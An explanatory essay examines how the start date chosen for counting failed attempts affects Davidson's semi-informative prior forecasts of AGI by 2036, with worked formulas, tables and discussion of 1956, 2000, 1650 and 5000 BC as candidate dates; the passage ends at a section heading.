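# The regime start-time in semi-informative priors over AGI timelines

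## What the start date does in Davidson's model

The regime start-time is the date from which a forecaster counts failed attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It is one of four inputs to the method Davidson developed for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). By AGI he means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

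Davidson imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, from which most people date AI research as a field. Once a year this person hears how much has gone into the research (time, researchers, computing power) and that nobody has built AGI yet, but hears nothing about any actual AI system. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year.

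Davidson mostly estimates the probability of AGI by the end of 2036. This allows comparison with a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%. Davidson's estimate is about 8%, a weighted average over several versions of the model, and other inputs that he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18%. These numbers use data to the end of 2020, so they are now useful for showing how the method works, not as current forecasts.

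### Laplace's rule of succession

The method grows out of a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Using the observed frequency of 100% as the probability would be far too confident after three mornings.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance p of a sunrise. Before any observations, he considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, which makes the average 1/2. Each sunrise shifts belief towards higher values, and after N sunrises in N days the average is (N + 1)/(N + 2), or 4/5 after three days. The formula can be read as if the observer started with two imaginary days already on record, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson calls these virtual observations.

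For AGI, a trial is a year of research, and all 64 trials from 1956 to the end of 2020 failed. Adding the virtual pair makes one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails as well, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. Laplace's rule gives the remaining probability, about 20%, to AGI by 2036.

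The same rule gives very strange answers for 1956. With no failures yet observed, it puts the chance of AGI in the first year of research at 50%. The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which is 1/11, so the rule gives a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a sensible person could have known this in 1956. Other standard priors meant to express ignorance do little better. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, gives 82% for the first decade. The Haldane prior errs in the opposite direction, since after a single failed year it implies that AGI is certain never to come.

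Sixty-four years of failure do not fully correct an overly optimistic starting probability. Under Laplace's rule, those failures are the only reason for doubt, so someone who also expected AGI to be hard should be more doubtful. Davidson points out that 20% is the highest probability of AGI by 2036 that any starting probability can produce, if failures are counted from 1956 and the model learns from them at the same rate as Laplace's rule. Less optimistic starting probabilities produce lower figures.

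Davidson's second complaint is that the result depends on the length chosen for a trial, even though nothing about AI differs between the calculations. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

### The four inputs

Laplace's calculation settles four things without argument, and Davidson turns each of them into a choice.

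| Input | What it sets | In Laplace's calculation | Davidson's central value for trials of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance of success on the first trial, before any failure | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How strongly failures lower the estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Regime start-time | Which failures count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial definition | The unit of effort | A calendar year | A calendar year |

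Write the first-trial probability as 1/N, the number of virtual successes as v, and the number of failures since the start date as n. The chance of success on the next trial is then

1/(N + n/v).

The formula is derived in the same way as Laplace's. An observer with v virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/N has Nv virtual observations in total. After n real failures, successes make up v/(Nv + n) of all observations, real and virtual, and dividing top and bottom by v gives the formula. With Laplace's values (N = 2, v = 1, n = 64), it gives 1/66, which matches his rule.

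With the central values, N is 300, n is 64 and v is 1, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. The 64 years without AGI have lowered the annual chance from 0.33% to 0.27%, or by a little under a fifth. Under Laplace's rule, the same years lower it from 50% to 1.5%. Starting from 1/364 and using the same method as before, the chance of AGI within sixteen years, by 2036, is about 4%.

In the model, the true chance of AGI, p, is the same in every trial. The estimate falls because the observer does not know p, and each failure is a reason to think it is smaller.

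Davidson bases his first-trial probability of 1/300 on comparisons between AGI and other difficult projects. With one virtual success, it implies a 25% chance of success within the first 100 years of effort and a 50% chance within 299. He looked at ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build (his eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years), at inventions that transformed work and society, and at notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 but calls all of his arguments for it fairly weak, even though he finds that this input affects the result more than any other. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as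 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300.

The number of virtual successes is the least intuitive of the four inputs. It measures how firmly the observer holds the first-trial probability. If an observer starts at 1/100 and then sees a hundred failures, their estimate falls to 1/1100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds the first fall much too large and the last much too small, and settles on values between 0.5 and 1.

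### A claim about which failures are evidence

Davidson defines the regime start-time as a time before which failure to develop AGI provides very little evidence about the chance of success afterward. The date enters the formula only through n, the number of failures after that date.

So the start date need not be when somebody first imagined AGI. People can imagine a machine for centuries without doing anything that might produce it, and its absence during that time is no reason to think it especially hard to build.

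The start date depends on when people began making attempts that, for all an observer knew, might have worked. It need not be the date on which AGI first became possible. If the earliest computers could have run AGI but nobody was trying to write the program, failure in those years would be almost worthless as evidence. If instead no machine before 1990 was powerful enough, but the isolated observer did not know that and was unsure whether AGI was easy or hard, 34 years of serious work without success would still have been a good reason to lean towards hard.

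Davidson says that someone who was already sure the field had no chance of reaching AGI in its first ten years can start the count in 1966. He adds that this is a rough fix, because the real chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero that year.

Readers disagree about how rough the assumption of a constant chance per trial is. When the explainer appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader called the assumption worthless, arguing that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success and that later ones do little better until the prerequisites exist. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries without success, so its history as a series of trials should begin only when an attempt could first have succeeded. Another reader replied that each test in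 Thomas Edison's search for a filament really was something like a lottery ticket, because carbonised cotton thread would have worked if he had tried it straight after his first metal filament, but he went through thousands of other materials before reaching it.

As the first reader pointed out, the two examples cover very different spans of time. Edison's tests took up a small part of the century that people spent on electric lighting. A constant chance of success is easier to defend over a run of broadly similar attempts than over the whole history of an idea. So besides sorting the evidence, the start date marks the point after which treating every year of effort alike is a tolerable simplification. Davidson grants that a constant chance is unrealistic even after that date. He also tried models in which AGI needs several successive steps. After about fifty years of effort, their yearly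 chances of success were within a factor of two of his simpler model's.

The start date is also separate from the first-trial probability, which expresses how hard AGI looked before the count began. Two people can agree on 1956 and still disagree about whether the chance of success in the first year was 1/100 or 1/1000. Mathematically, though, changing one input can have the same effect as changing the other. With one virtual success, someone who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures ends up at 1/20. Someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen no failures holds the same belief, and ten more failures take both of them to 1/30. A forecaster who thinks some failures before 1956 should count can therefore keep 1956 and lower the first-trial probability to match. The two inputs still need different justifications, because the first-trial probability depends on what kind of project AGI is, while the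 start date depends on which past efforts were real attempts.

Finally, the trial definition sets the unit in which the forecaster counts effort. Davidson defines a trial as a year of sustained AI research, so a year without any would not count. He also uses a 1% rise in total researcher-years, and a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. The number of failures since a given start date depends on which definition is used, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have not grown at the steady pace of the calendar.

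Using shorter trials changes almost nothing, provided that the first-trial probability is adjusted to match. If the trials are months instead of years, the 300 years become 3,600 months and the 64 failures become 768. The chance of success in the next month is then 1/4,368, or roughly 1/364 over a year. Adjusting the first-trial probability removes the second fault in Laplace's rule, which gave the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it was.

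### What the person in isolation may know

Davidson lets the person in isolation know that scientific research has produced many important technologies over the last few centuries, that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and that AGI would have an enormous effect on society. The person can also use some common sense to rule out unreasonable forecasts. For example, after 500 years of failure, they should think AGI is less likely to arrive in the next year than they would after 50.

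Some of this knowledge dates from after 1956. In a footnote, Davidson considers the objection that AI was then a new branch of computer science and might have been a passing fad. He responds by also telling the person that AI would become a serious field that kept AGI as a central aim. This matters for the start date because the early years count as evidence only if people were seriously trying to build AGI.

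The person may not use any information about what AI systems can do or how they do it. This means they may not estimate what fraction of the way to AGI researchers have come, compare AI systems with the brain, or ask AI researchers when they expect to succeed. They may not even rule out AGI by 2023 on the grounds that the best systems of 2020 were too far from it. Davidson relaxes these restrictions in places when he measures effort in computing power.

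Many people consider this the most important evidence, and Davidson lists its absence among the weaknesses of the approach. He offers the result as a starting point for readers to revise using what they know about real systems. The more they trust that knowledge, the less the starting point matters. He also says the model's near-term probabilities are too high, and he works out one correction. A reader in 2021 who was confident, from the state of the technology, that nobody would build AGI before the end of 2025 could count those five years as failures in advance. This lowers Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

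## How much the start date changes the chance of AGI by 2036

Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%, assuming that each calendar year is a trial, with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300. The change has a much larger effect for someone who initially thought AGI would be easy, and almost none for someone who thought it would take a thousand years.

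### A formula for the forecast

After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), so the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Each further failure adds one to the top and bottom of this fraction. The chance that the next m years all fail is therefore

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1).

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. Mathematicians say that such a product telescopes. Only the first numerator and the last denominator remain, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Writing M for N − 1 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one of the m years succeeds:

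P = m/(M + n + m).

Here m is the number of trials still to come and n is the number of failures since the start date. M is the median number of trials that the forecaster expected at the outset, because when n is 0, P is one half exactly when m equals M. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, M is 299.

There are 16 trials from 2021 to the end of 2036. A 1956 start gives 64 failures so far, so P is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. A 2000 start gives 20 failures, which raises P to 16/(299 + 20 + 16), or 4.8%.

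Davidson calculates the chance of AGI by 2036 for four first-trial probabilities and five start dates. The start dates range from 5000 BC, when humans made early efforts to automate work, to 2000, when brain-scale computing power became affordable.

| Start date | Starting at 1/50 | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
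| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

The last row treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. Davidson calls that misleading and corrects for it.

### Why the date matters more to an optimist

The formula adds M and n, so moving the start date forward by 44 years has the same effect as expecting AGI 44 years sooner at the outset. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the initial expected wait is 999 years, and the later start raises the forecast from 1.48% to 1.55%, a relative increase of only 4%. The relative increase is 13% at 1/300, about a third at 1/100 and about a half at 1/50.

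The start date matters most under Laplace's rule. Its first-trial probability of 1/2 makes M equal to 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which failures are counted. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with a start date of 1800, 20% with 1956 and 43% with 2000.

The start date also caps P at m/(n + m), however easy AGI looked at the outset. This gives the 20% limit for a 1956 start, and limits of 44% for 2000 and about 4% for 1650. An early start date therefore always produces a low forecast, but a late one produces a high forecast only if AGI also looked easy enough at the outset.

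Davidson favours first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100. Within that range, the choice between 1956 and 2000 as the start date changes the forecast by at most about a third, while moving from one end of the range to the other changes it sixfold. He therefore concludes that the start date makes little difference as long as each trial is one year.

### Trading one input for the other

If the regime starts in 2000 with a 1/300 annual chance of AGI, that chance falls to 1/320 by the end of 2020, because each year without AGI adds 1 to the denominator. A 1956 start at 1/256 also reaches 1/320 by then. Both give a 4.8% chance of AGI by 2036, and their estimates will stay equal if more years pass without AGI.

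They did disagree about the twentieth century. The person who started at 1/256 gave AGI about a 15% chance of arriving before 2000, while the person who started counting in 2000 effectively gave it none. AGI did not arrive, which is weak evidence for the later start. A reader who began with equal confidence in the two views should now favor the later start by about 54 to 46. This doesn't change the forecast, because both views give AGI a 4.8% chance by 2036. We can't tell from the record of failure whether the early research was a poor test or AGI simply looked a little easier in 1956.

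A higher first-trial probability can make up for an earlier start date only up to a point. A first-trial probability of 1/100 with a 2000 start gives the same forecast as 1/56 with a 1956 start. That is just below 1/50, and Davidson thinks values above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. For 1/50 with a 2000 start, the matching 1956 value is 1/6. Someone who defends the 19% in the table must therefore argue either that research before 2000 was not a real test or that the Dartmouth researchers had a one in six chance of building AGI in their first year. If the first-trial probability with a 2000 start is above 1/45, no first-trial probability with a 1956 start gives the same forecast.

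### Should the first-trial probability stay fixed?

Davidson's table varies the start date and holds the first-trial probability fixed. This isolates the effect of the date, but I doubt many people who change their minds about the date would keep all their other assumptions the same.

 

Someone might choose 2000 because they think serious work on AGI only began then. They can keep the first-trial probability of 1/300, because it corresponds to a 25% chance of success within the first century of effort, now counted from 2000.

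Someone else might choose 2000 because earlier machines were too weak, but still count the research since 1956 as part of the project. Davidson's historical examples measure how long fields took from when their efforts began, including the years when success was out of reach. On this view the 25% still applies to the century that began in 1956, but all of it must fall within the 56 years after 2000. That requires a first-trial probability of about 1/168 in 2000, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 7.9%. Moving the date while keeping 1/300 fixed adds only 0.6 percentage points, so the reason for the move matters more than the move itself. Davidson makes a similar adjustment when he compares his model with ones in which AGI needs several steps, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same.

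Early start dates raise the opposite problem. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies an even chance of AGI by 1949 if the start date is 1650, and before 4700 BC if it is 5000 BC. Nobody should have believed either forecast, so anyone who chooses such a date needs a much lower first-trial probability or a different way of counting the early years.

The first-trial probability may also already reflect some of the failures. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a commenter suggested that Davidson was "updating twice". The commenter argued that people know AGI is a highly ambitious goal partly because 65 years of work have not achieved it, so lowering the first-trial probability because the goal is ambitious and then updating on the failures counts the same evidence twice.

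Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour, and that he had struggled to find historical comparisons to support anything above 1/50. But he granted that knowing about the failure might have made his range too conservative. If his central value of 1/300 already included every failure up to 2020, the correct n would be 0 and the forecast would be 5.1% instead of 4.2%, which is the largest change this could make at that value.

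### Fewer virtual successes widen the gap

With 0.5 virtual successes, the lower end of Davidson's range, each failure adds two to the denominator of the yearly chance instead of one, so the 44 disputed years add 88. The product no longer telescopes and has to be multiplied out year by year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3.6% for a 1956 start and 4.4% for a 2000 start. This is a relative increase of 24%, compared with 13% with one virtual success. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the two forecasts are 6.4% and 9.9%.

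The number of virtual successes also affects how much a change in start date shifts the equivalent first-trial probability. With 0.5 virtual successes, a first-trial probability of 1/300 with a 2000 start is equivalent to 1/212 with a 1956 start. A footnote in Davidson gives a conversion that multiplies the number of failures by the number of virtual successes, but his formula for the yearly chance requires dividing by it. This error doesn't affect his worked example, which uses one virtual success.

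### Does a long record of failure make AGI unlikely soon?

Davidson rejects the argument that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon because people have tried to build it for decades and failed. Comparing the formula's forecast with no failures to its forecast with all 64 shows how much they change the result.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, ignoring past failures | Chance by 2036, counting from 1956 |
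|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures so far sharply lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but they barely change the forecast of someone who started at 1/1000, because that person expected decades of failure all along. A 1% forecast with a 1956 start requires an M of 1,520, so the forecaster must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take about fifteen centuries. Davidson argues that such pessimism needs its own defence, and he thinks the record of failure is better used against confidence in very short timelines.

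Davidson's conclusion can be disputed because it depends on failures lowering the estimate at a moderate rate. With 0.1 virtual successes, the forecast for a first-trial probability of 1/100 falls from 8.9% to 2.0%. That setting suits someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be either easy or extremely hard, though Davidson sees no good reason to have thought so.

Giving some probability to AGI being impossible can also make the failures count for more. In the forum discussion, Davidson considered someone who starts with 20% on impossibility and 80% on Laplace's rule. Sixty-four failures raise the weight on impossibility above 90%, and the forecast for 2036 falls below 2%. If the same person replaces Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight on impossibility rises only to 29% and the forecast is 6.3%. The failures therefore greatly lower the forecast for someone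 who began with both extreme optimism and serious doubt that AGI was possible. That combination is strange, and Davidson uses the example as another reason to avoid Laplace's rule.

Davidson is also suspicious of a more hopeful inference from the same record, that something which has gone on for 64 years will probably go on for about another 64. Under the formula, the median remaining wait is M + n years. With a 1956 start, this is 65 years under Laplace's rule but 363 with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Keeping that probability but moving the start to 2000 gives 319. Davidson compares the mistake to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for one more, when an observer already knows that most buildings last longer than that.

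### Carrying the count to the end of 2025

After five more years without AGI, n (the years since the start date) is five higher and m (the years left until 2036) is five lower. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 11/(299 + 69 + 11), or 2.9%, for a 1956 start and 11/(299 + 25 + 11), or 3.3%, for a 2000 start.

Each year that passes without AGI lowers m by one and raises n by one, so the denominators stay at 379 and 335. The forecast therefore falls by the same amount each year, about a quarter of a percentage point with a 1956 start, and the forecast with a 2000 start stays 13% higher than the one with a 1956 start.

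Nearly all of the fall comes from the shorter time left before 2036. Even if the five additional years without AGI had carried no information, the forecast with a 1956 start date would have dropped from 4.22% to 2.94%. Counting those years as evidence lowers it slightly further, to 2.90%. A forecaster who still forecasts sixteen years ahead, moving the deadline to 2041, gets 4.2% again.

Davidson's overall estimate drops from 8.0% to 4.6% when he rules out AGI through 2025. Losing five of the sixteen years would by itself leave about 5.5%. The rest of the drop probably comes from the versions of his model that measure effort in researchers and computing power, where five years of rapid growth contain many more trials. In the forum discussion, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at roughly 4% for someone who rules out AGI through 2028.

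### What counts as another failure

These updated figures assume that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025. Davidson's definition of AGI is demanding. In 2021 he named running a company, writing a novel, conducting scientific research and being a good parent as tasks on which AI was not close to human performance. A system that mastered research but could not run a company would not meet the definition, so the year it was built would still count as a failure.

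The formula doesn't count partial success, so a year in which AI systems mastered half the tasks on that list would add one to n and slightly lower the forecast, just as a year in which they mastered none would. Davidson left other evidence for readers to weigh, and some of it pointed to higher probabilities than his. He mentioned surveys of experts and a draft study by his colleague Ajeya Cotra of how much computation a transformative system might need.

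Davidson now works at Forethought, where his research includes how quickly AI might go from broadly human-level to superintelligent. His description of that work gives no date for AGI, so it provides no newer figure to compare with the 8%.

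## Which date to count from

A start date meets Davidson's definition if failure before it gives very little evidence about the chance of success after it. On its own, this rules out only dates that are too late, because they leave out real attempts at AGI. It allows 5000 BC or any earlier year, since we learn nothing about AGI from its absence before then. Davidson also thinks of the start date as the time when serious research on AI began, which rules out dates that are too early, because they include many years without real attempts.

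### 1956 and 1945

The case for 1956 is based on what the field's founders said they wanted. In their proposal for the Dartmouth conference, John McCarthy and his co-authors conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They planned to look for ways to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. In the notes to the Open Philanthropy web version of his report, Davidson also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the field's goal had always been human-level or superhuman AI. As Epoch AI puts the argument, if people first tried seriously to build AGI in 1956, its absence before then isn't very informative.

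Counting from 1956 assumes that researchers who aimed to build AGI were already making attempts that might have worked. They may instead have spent most of their time on narrower problems and left AGI for later. A stronger objection is that treating each calendar year as one trial gives 1957 as much weight as 2019, though the field was tiny in the 1950s. Davidson supposes that it had about ten researchers in 1956, and he cites a count of 22,400 who published in 2019.

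The early failures still provide some information. Nobody in 1956 knew that AGI wasn't easy, and if it had been, ten people might have managed it. Ten people failing for ten years is decent evidence against AGI being easy, but little evidence about whether it takes one century or three. So the objection is a better reason to give the early years less weight than to drop them.

The argument for starting in 1945 is that once a digital computer existed, somebody could in principle have written an AGI program. But hardly anyone was trying to, and a year without sustained AI research isn't a trial, so the earlier start adds few failures, and perhaps none. Even if all eleven extra years count as failures, they lower the chance of AGI by 2036 by only about a tenth of a percentage point, assuming a first-trial probability of 1/300.

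### 1650 and 5000 BC

Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Early AI researchers worked on a similar idea, so one could call the philosophers the first people to work on AGI. But they had no machine to run their systems on, so the absence of AGI in 1750 is almost no evidence of how hard AGI is to build.

Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested historical comparisons that start equally early, such as flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, or computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Anyone who starts counting from when the idea of AGI first appeared should also use such comparisons to set the first-trial probability. Counted this way, flight took more than two thousand years, which suggests a probability well below 1/300. Davidson says he isn't sure what values these comparisons would give.

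The argument for 5000 BC is that people have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and AGI would let them automate all of it, so they have always been attempting what AI researchers attempt now. This only works if trying to automate one task is also an attempt to automate every task. That is hard to believe of a plough or a water mill, since nobody building a mill had any chance of ending up with AGI.

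Davidson's reply works even if one accepts the argument. He points out that technology advances much faster now than in ancient times, on every measure he knows of, even though people may already have made most of the easy discoveries. A year in antiquity should therefore have had a much smaller chance of producing AGI than a year today, and the lack of AGI in that year should count for less. He tries three ways of weighting the years.

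One uses world population, assuming that twice as many people make twice as much progress. Another uses the percentage growth of the world economy, which he considers a better sign of technical progress but harder to measure for early periods. The last uses percentage growth in French GDP per person. He chose France because the data exist and it was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

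In each case he scales the weights so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each. If the world economy had grown by 4% a year over that period, an ancient year with 0.1% growth would count as one fortieth of a trial. The table gives the resulting number of trials before 1956 and the chance of AGI by 2036 for different first-trial probabilities.

| Weight given to years before 1956 | Trials, 5000 BC to 1956 | Starting at 1/2 | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1000 |
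|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a modern year | About 6,955 | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| World economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| World population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Growth in French GDP per person | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| None | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

On average, a year before 1956 counts for 1/50 to 1/32 as much as a modern year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, including seven thousand years of history then lowers the forecast from 4.2% to about 3%. If all years counted equally, the forecast would fall to 0.22%. Davidson concludes that very early start dates keep the forecast between 1% and 7% whatever the first-trial probability. He treats this as a reason to avoid the top of his own range, which runs up to 9%.

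He expects the French figures to understate ancient progress, because better technology then often increased the population instead of making people richer. World economic growth includes population growth, so it doesn't have this problem, and it gives the highest count. The true figure may therefore be nearer 220 than 139, though the difference changes the forecast by less than half a percentage point at 1/300.

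The weights also raise the forecast for a 1650 start. If all the years from 1650 to 1956 count in full, they add 306 failures, more than any of the three weightings gives for the whole period since 5000 BC. An unweighted 1650 start therefore produces a forecast of 2.3%, lower than the weighted forecasts for a start more than six thousand years earlier. With Davidson's weights, a 1650 start must give between 2.7% and 4.2%.

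Weighting doesn't make the premise plausible, however. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start in 5000 BC, the weighted counts still imply a 32% to 42% chance of AGI arriving before 1956, with most of that chance falling before computers existed. This is far too high. The weights count all technical progress in full, including progress in farming and shipbuilding, whether or not it could have led to AGI. Davidson's figures are therefore best read as a limit on how far the distant past could lower the forecast, even for someone who takes the argument for 5000 BC seriously.

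Such a reader can get the same result by keeping 1956 and lowering the first-trial probability, from 1/300 to 1/439 with the French weights.

### 2000 and the hardware objection

The case for 2000 is that earlier computers were too weak. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain on cognitive tasks. His median estimate was 10^15 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Davidson counts from the first year when a machine that fast cost $1 billion or less. He puts this at around 2000, using historical prices from the research group AI Impacts.

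The year 2000 fits the definition for someone certain that no earlier machine could have run AGI, because they would have expected the failures from 1956 to 2000 whether programming AGI was easy or hard.

Someone who is unsure which start date is right should give some weight to the early failures. Suppose they give equal odds to the view that hardware ruled out AGI until 2000 and the view that hardware was never the obstacle. On either view, they give AGI a 1/300 chance in the first year it was possible. The absence of AGI before 2000 was certain on the hardware view and 87% likely on the other. By the end of 2020, the odds have moved only slightly, to about 53 to 47 in favour of the hardware view. The combined forecast is 4.5%, roughly midway between the forecasts for the two dates.

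Davidson's person in isolation can't be confident about the hardware, because the argument for 2000 relies on a kind of comparison with the brain that the rules forbid. Since they can't know that anything changed in 2000, they have little reason to disregard the failures before then.

The date is also less precise than it looks. By Davidson's figures, the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, or about tenfold every six years. The date therefore moves to about 2012 if matching the brain takes a hundred times more computing power than Carlsmith's median, or to about 1988 if it takes a hundred times less. Lowering the $1 billion limit to $10 million would also move the date to about 2012.

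It is also unclear whether matching the brain's speed is the right requirement. A machine that runs only as fast as a brain needs thirty years to do the computing that a brain does by the age of thirty. If AGI has to learn as much as a person does, a machine switched on in 2000 would have been only two thirds of the way through by the end of 2020, so 2000 is too early. But the brain shows only that one design works at a certain speed, and a clever enough program might need much less computing power, in which case 2000 is too late.

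Davidson gives the hardware argument limited weight when trials are calendar years. He uses 1956 in his central estimate and 2000 only in his high-end estimate. This seems right for someone bound by his rules. A reader free to use what they know about computers could reasonably put more weight on 2000, but would then have to decide whether the work done before that date brought AGI any closer. That decision can matter more than the date, as the earlier comparison of first-trial probabilities showed.

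### Was there a sharp start at all?

AGI could not have arrived in 1957, because it requires many advances that build on one another and a year of work wasn't enough to make them. But the model gives AGI a higher chance of arriving in the first year than in any later one, because no failures have lowered the estimate by then.

Davidson's simplest answer is to start in 1966, which raises the forecast at 1/300 from 4.2% to 4.3%. He doesn't think the delay can be very long, because someone deeply unsure how hard AGI is shouldn't still have thought it almost impossible thirty years after Dartmouth. Starting as late as 1986 would give 4.6%.

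This fix is rough because the real chance would have risen gradually, but Davidson's method of weighting years can account for that. Suppose a year's weight climbs steadily from zero in 1956 to one in 1986. Those thirty years then count as fifteen trials, the same as with a sharp start in 1971, and the forecast is 4.4%. At this first-trial probability, a single start date near the middle of the rise therefore gives almost the same answer as a gradual start.

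Davidson admits that the need for successive steps might also affect the years after a later start, so his other answer is to include the steps in the model. Suppose AGI requires two independent achievements and people have worked on both since 1956. If each has a first-trial probability of 1/100, each has about a 50% chance of arriving within a century. The chance that both arrive is then about 25%, the same as for a single achievement with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

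The estimates for the early years now look much more realistic. The chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 300, and the chance in the first decade is 0.8% instead of 3.2%. But by 2021 the yearly chance is 1 in 290, slightly higher than the simpler model's 1 in 364. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, or 6.9% if AGI requires a hundred achievements.

Adding requirements raises the forecast because Davidson keeps the chance of success within the first century at 25%, so making AGI less likely in the early decades makes it more likely in the later ones. Requiring the steps to happen in a fixed order strengthens the effect. With ten such steps, the yearly chance stays below that of the simpler model for about fifty years and then rises above it.

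The agreement within a factor of two also depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Someone who knows only that AGI doesn't exist after 64 years must allow that just one step might be missing. Knowing how many remain can change the estimate drastically. If AGI requires three independent achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/60, the chance of completing all three in the first century is again about 25%. But if all three are still missing at the end of 2020, the chance of completing them by 2036 is only about 0.15%.

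Davidson's rules exclude this kind of knowledge. He also warns that independence is a strong assumption, since quick success with some achievements would normally suggest the others are easier too. Still, the example shows where the simple model is weakest. A critic who can identify several separate obstacles has a much better argument for a low forecast than one who only points to the years without AGI.

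Each achievement in the example can also have its own start date, and people may have begun serious work on some of the missing ones only recently. Davidson mentions this possibility, giving five years as an example, but did not model it. If people had been working on all three missing achievements for only five years by the end of 2020, the forecast would be 0.8%, about five times higher than if they had been working on them since 1956. By comparison, for AGI as a single goal, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast by only 13%.

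Some readers doubt that refinements like these are enough. The LessWrong reader who rejected a constant chance of success accepted treating AGI research as a series of trials, but denied that there was a clear first trial or that we could infer much about later trials from its probability. The first objection matters little, because moving the first trial anywhere between 1945 and 1966 keeps the forecast between 4.1% and 4.3% when the first-trial probability is 1/300. The second is more serious, because Davidson chooses one probability based on the history of other technologies and applies it to every period of AI research.

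He argues that the constant chance doesn't have to be literally true, because the forecast depends on how the model spreads probability over the years. He expects any other reasonable spread, chosen using the same beliefs about difficulty, to change the forecast by less than a factor of two. The models with several steps support this, but he tried only a few kinds of them and says the argument is not conclusive.

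One academic reviewer of the report also worried about how it handled change over time. The reviewer argued that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster has to recalculate the inputs after each one. Political events, such as the election of a government hostile to AI research or an attack on a country that seemed close to AGI, could also change the chance of success. The reviewer gave more weight than Davidson did to the order of breakthroughs and how the inputs change with them.

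Breakthroughs of this kind would be natural start dates. If one changes the problem enough, failure before it is little evidence about the chance of success afterwards, as the definition requires. The count would then restart at each such breakthrough. But Davidson's person in isolation hears nothing about breakthroughs, so they would never know when to restart it.

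## Start dates when effort is measured in research or computing power

The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have both grown exponentially, and Davidson's person in isolation may know both. If trials are counted by either measure, the years from 1956 to 2020 contain many more failed trials relative to the number expected, so the choice of start date matters more.

### Why a trial is a percentage increase

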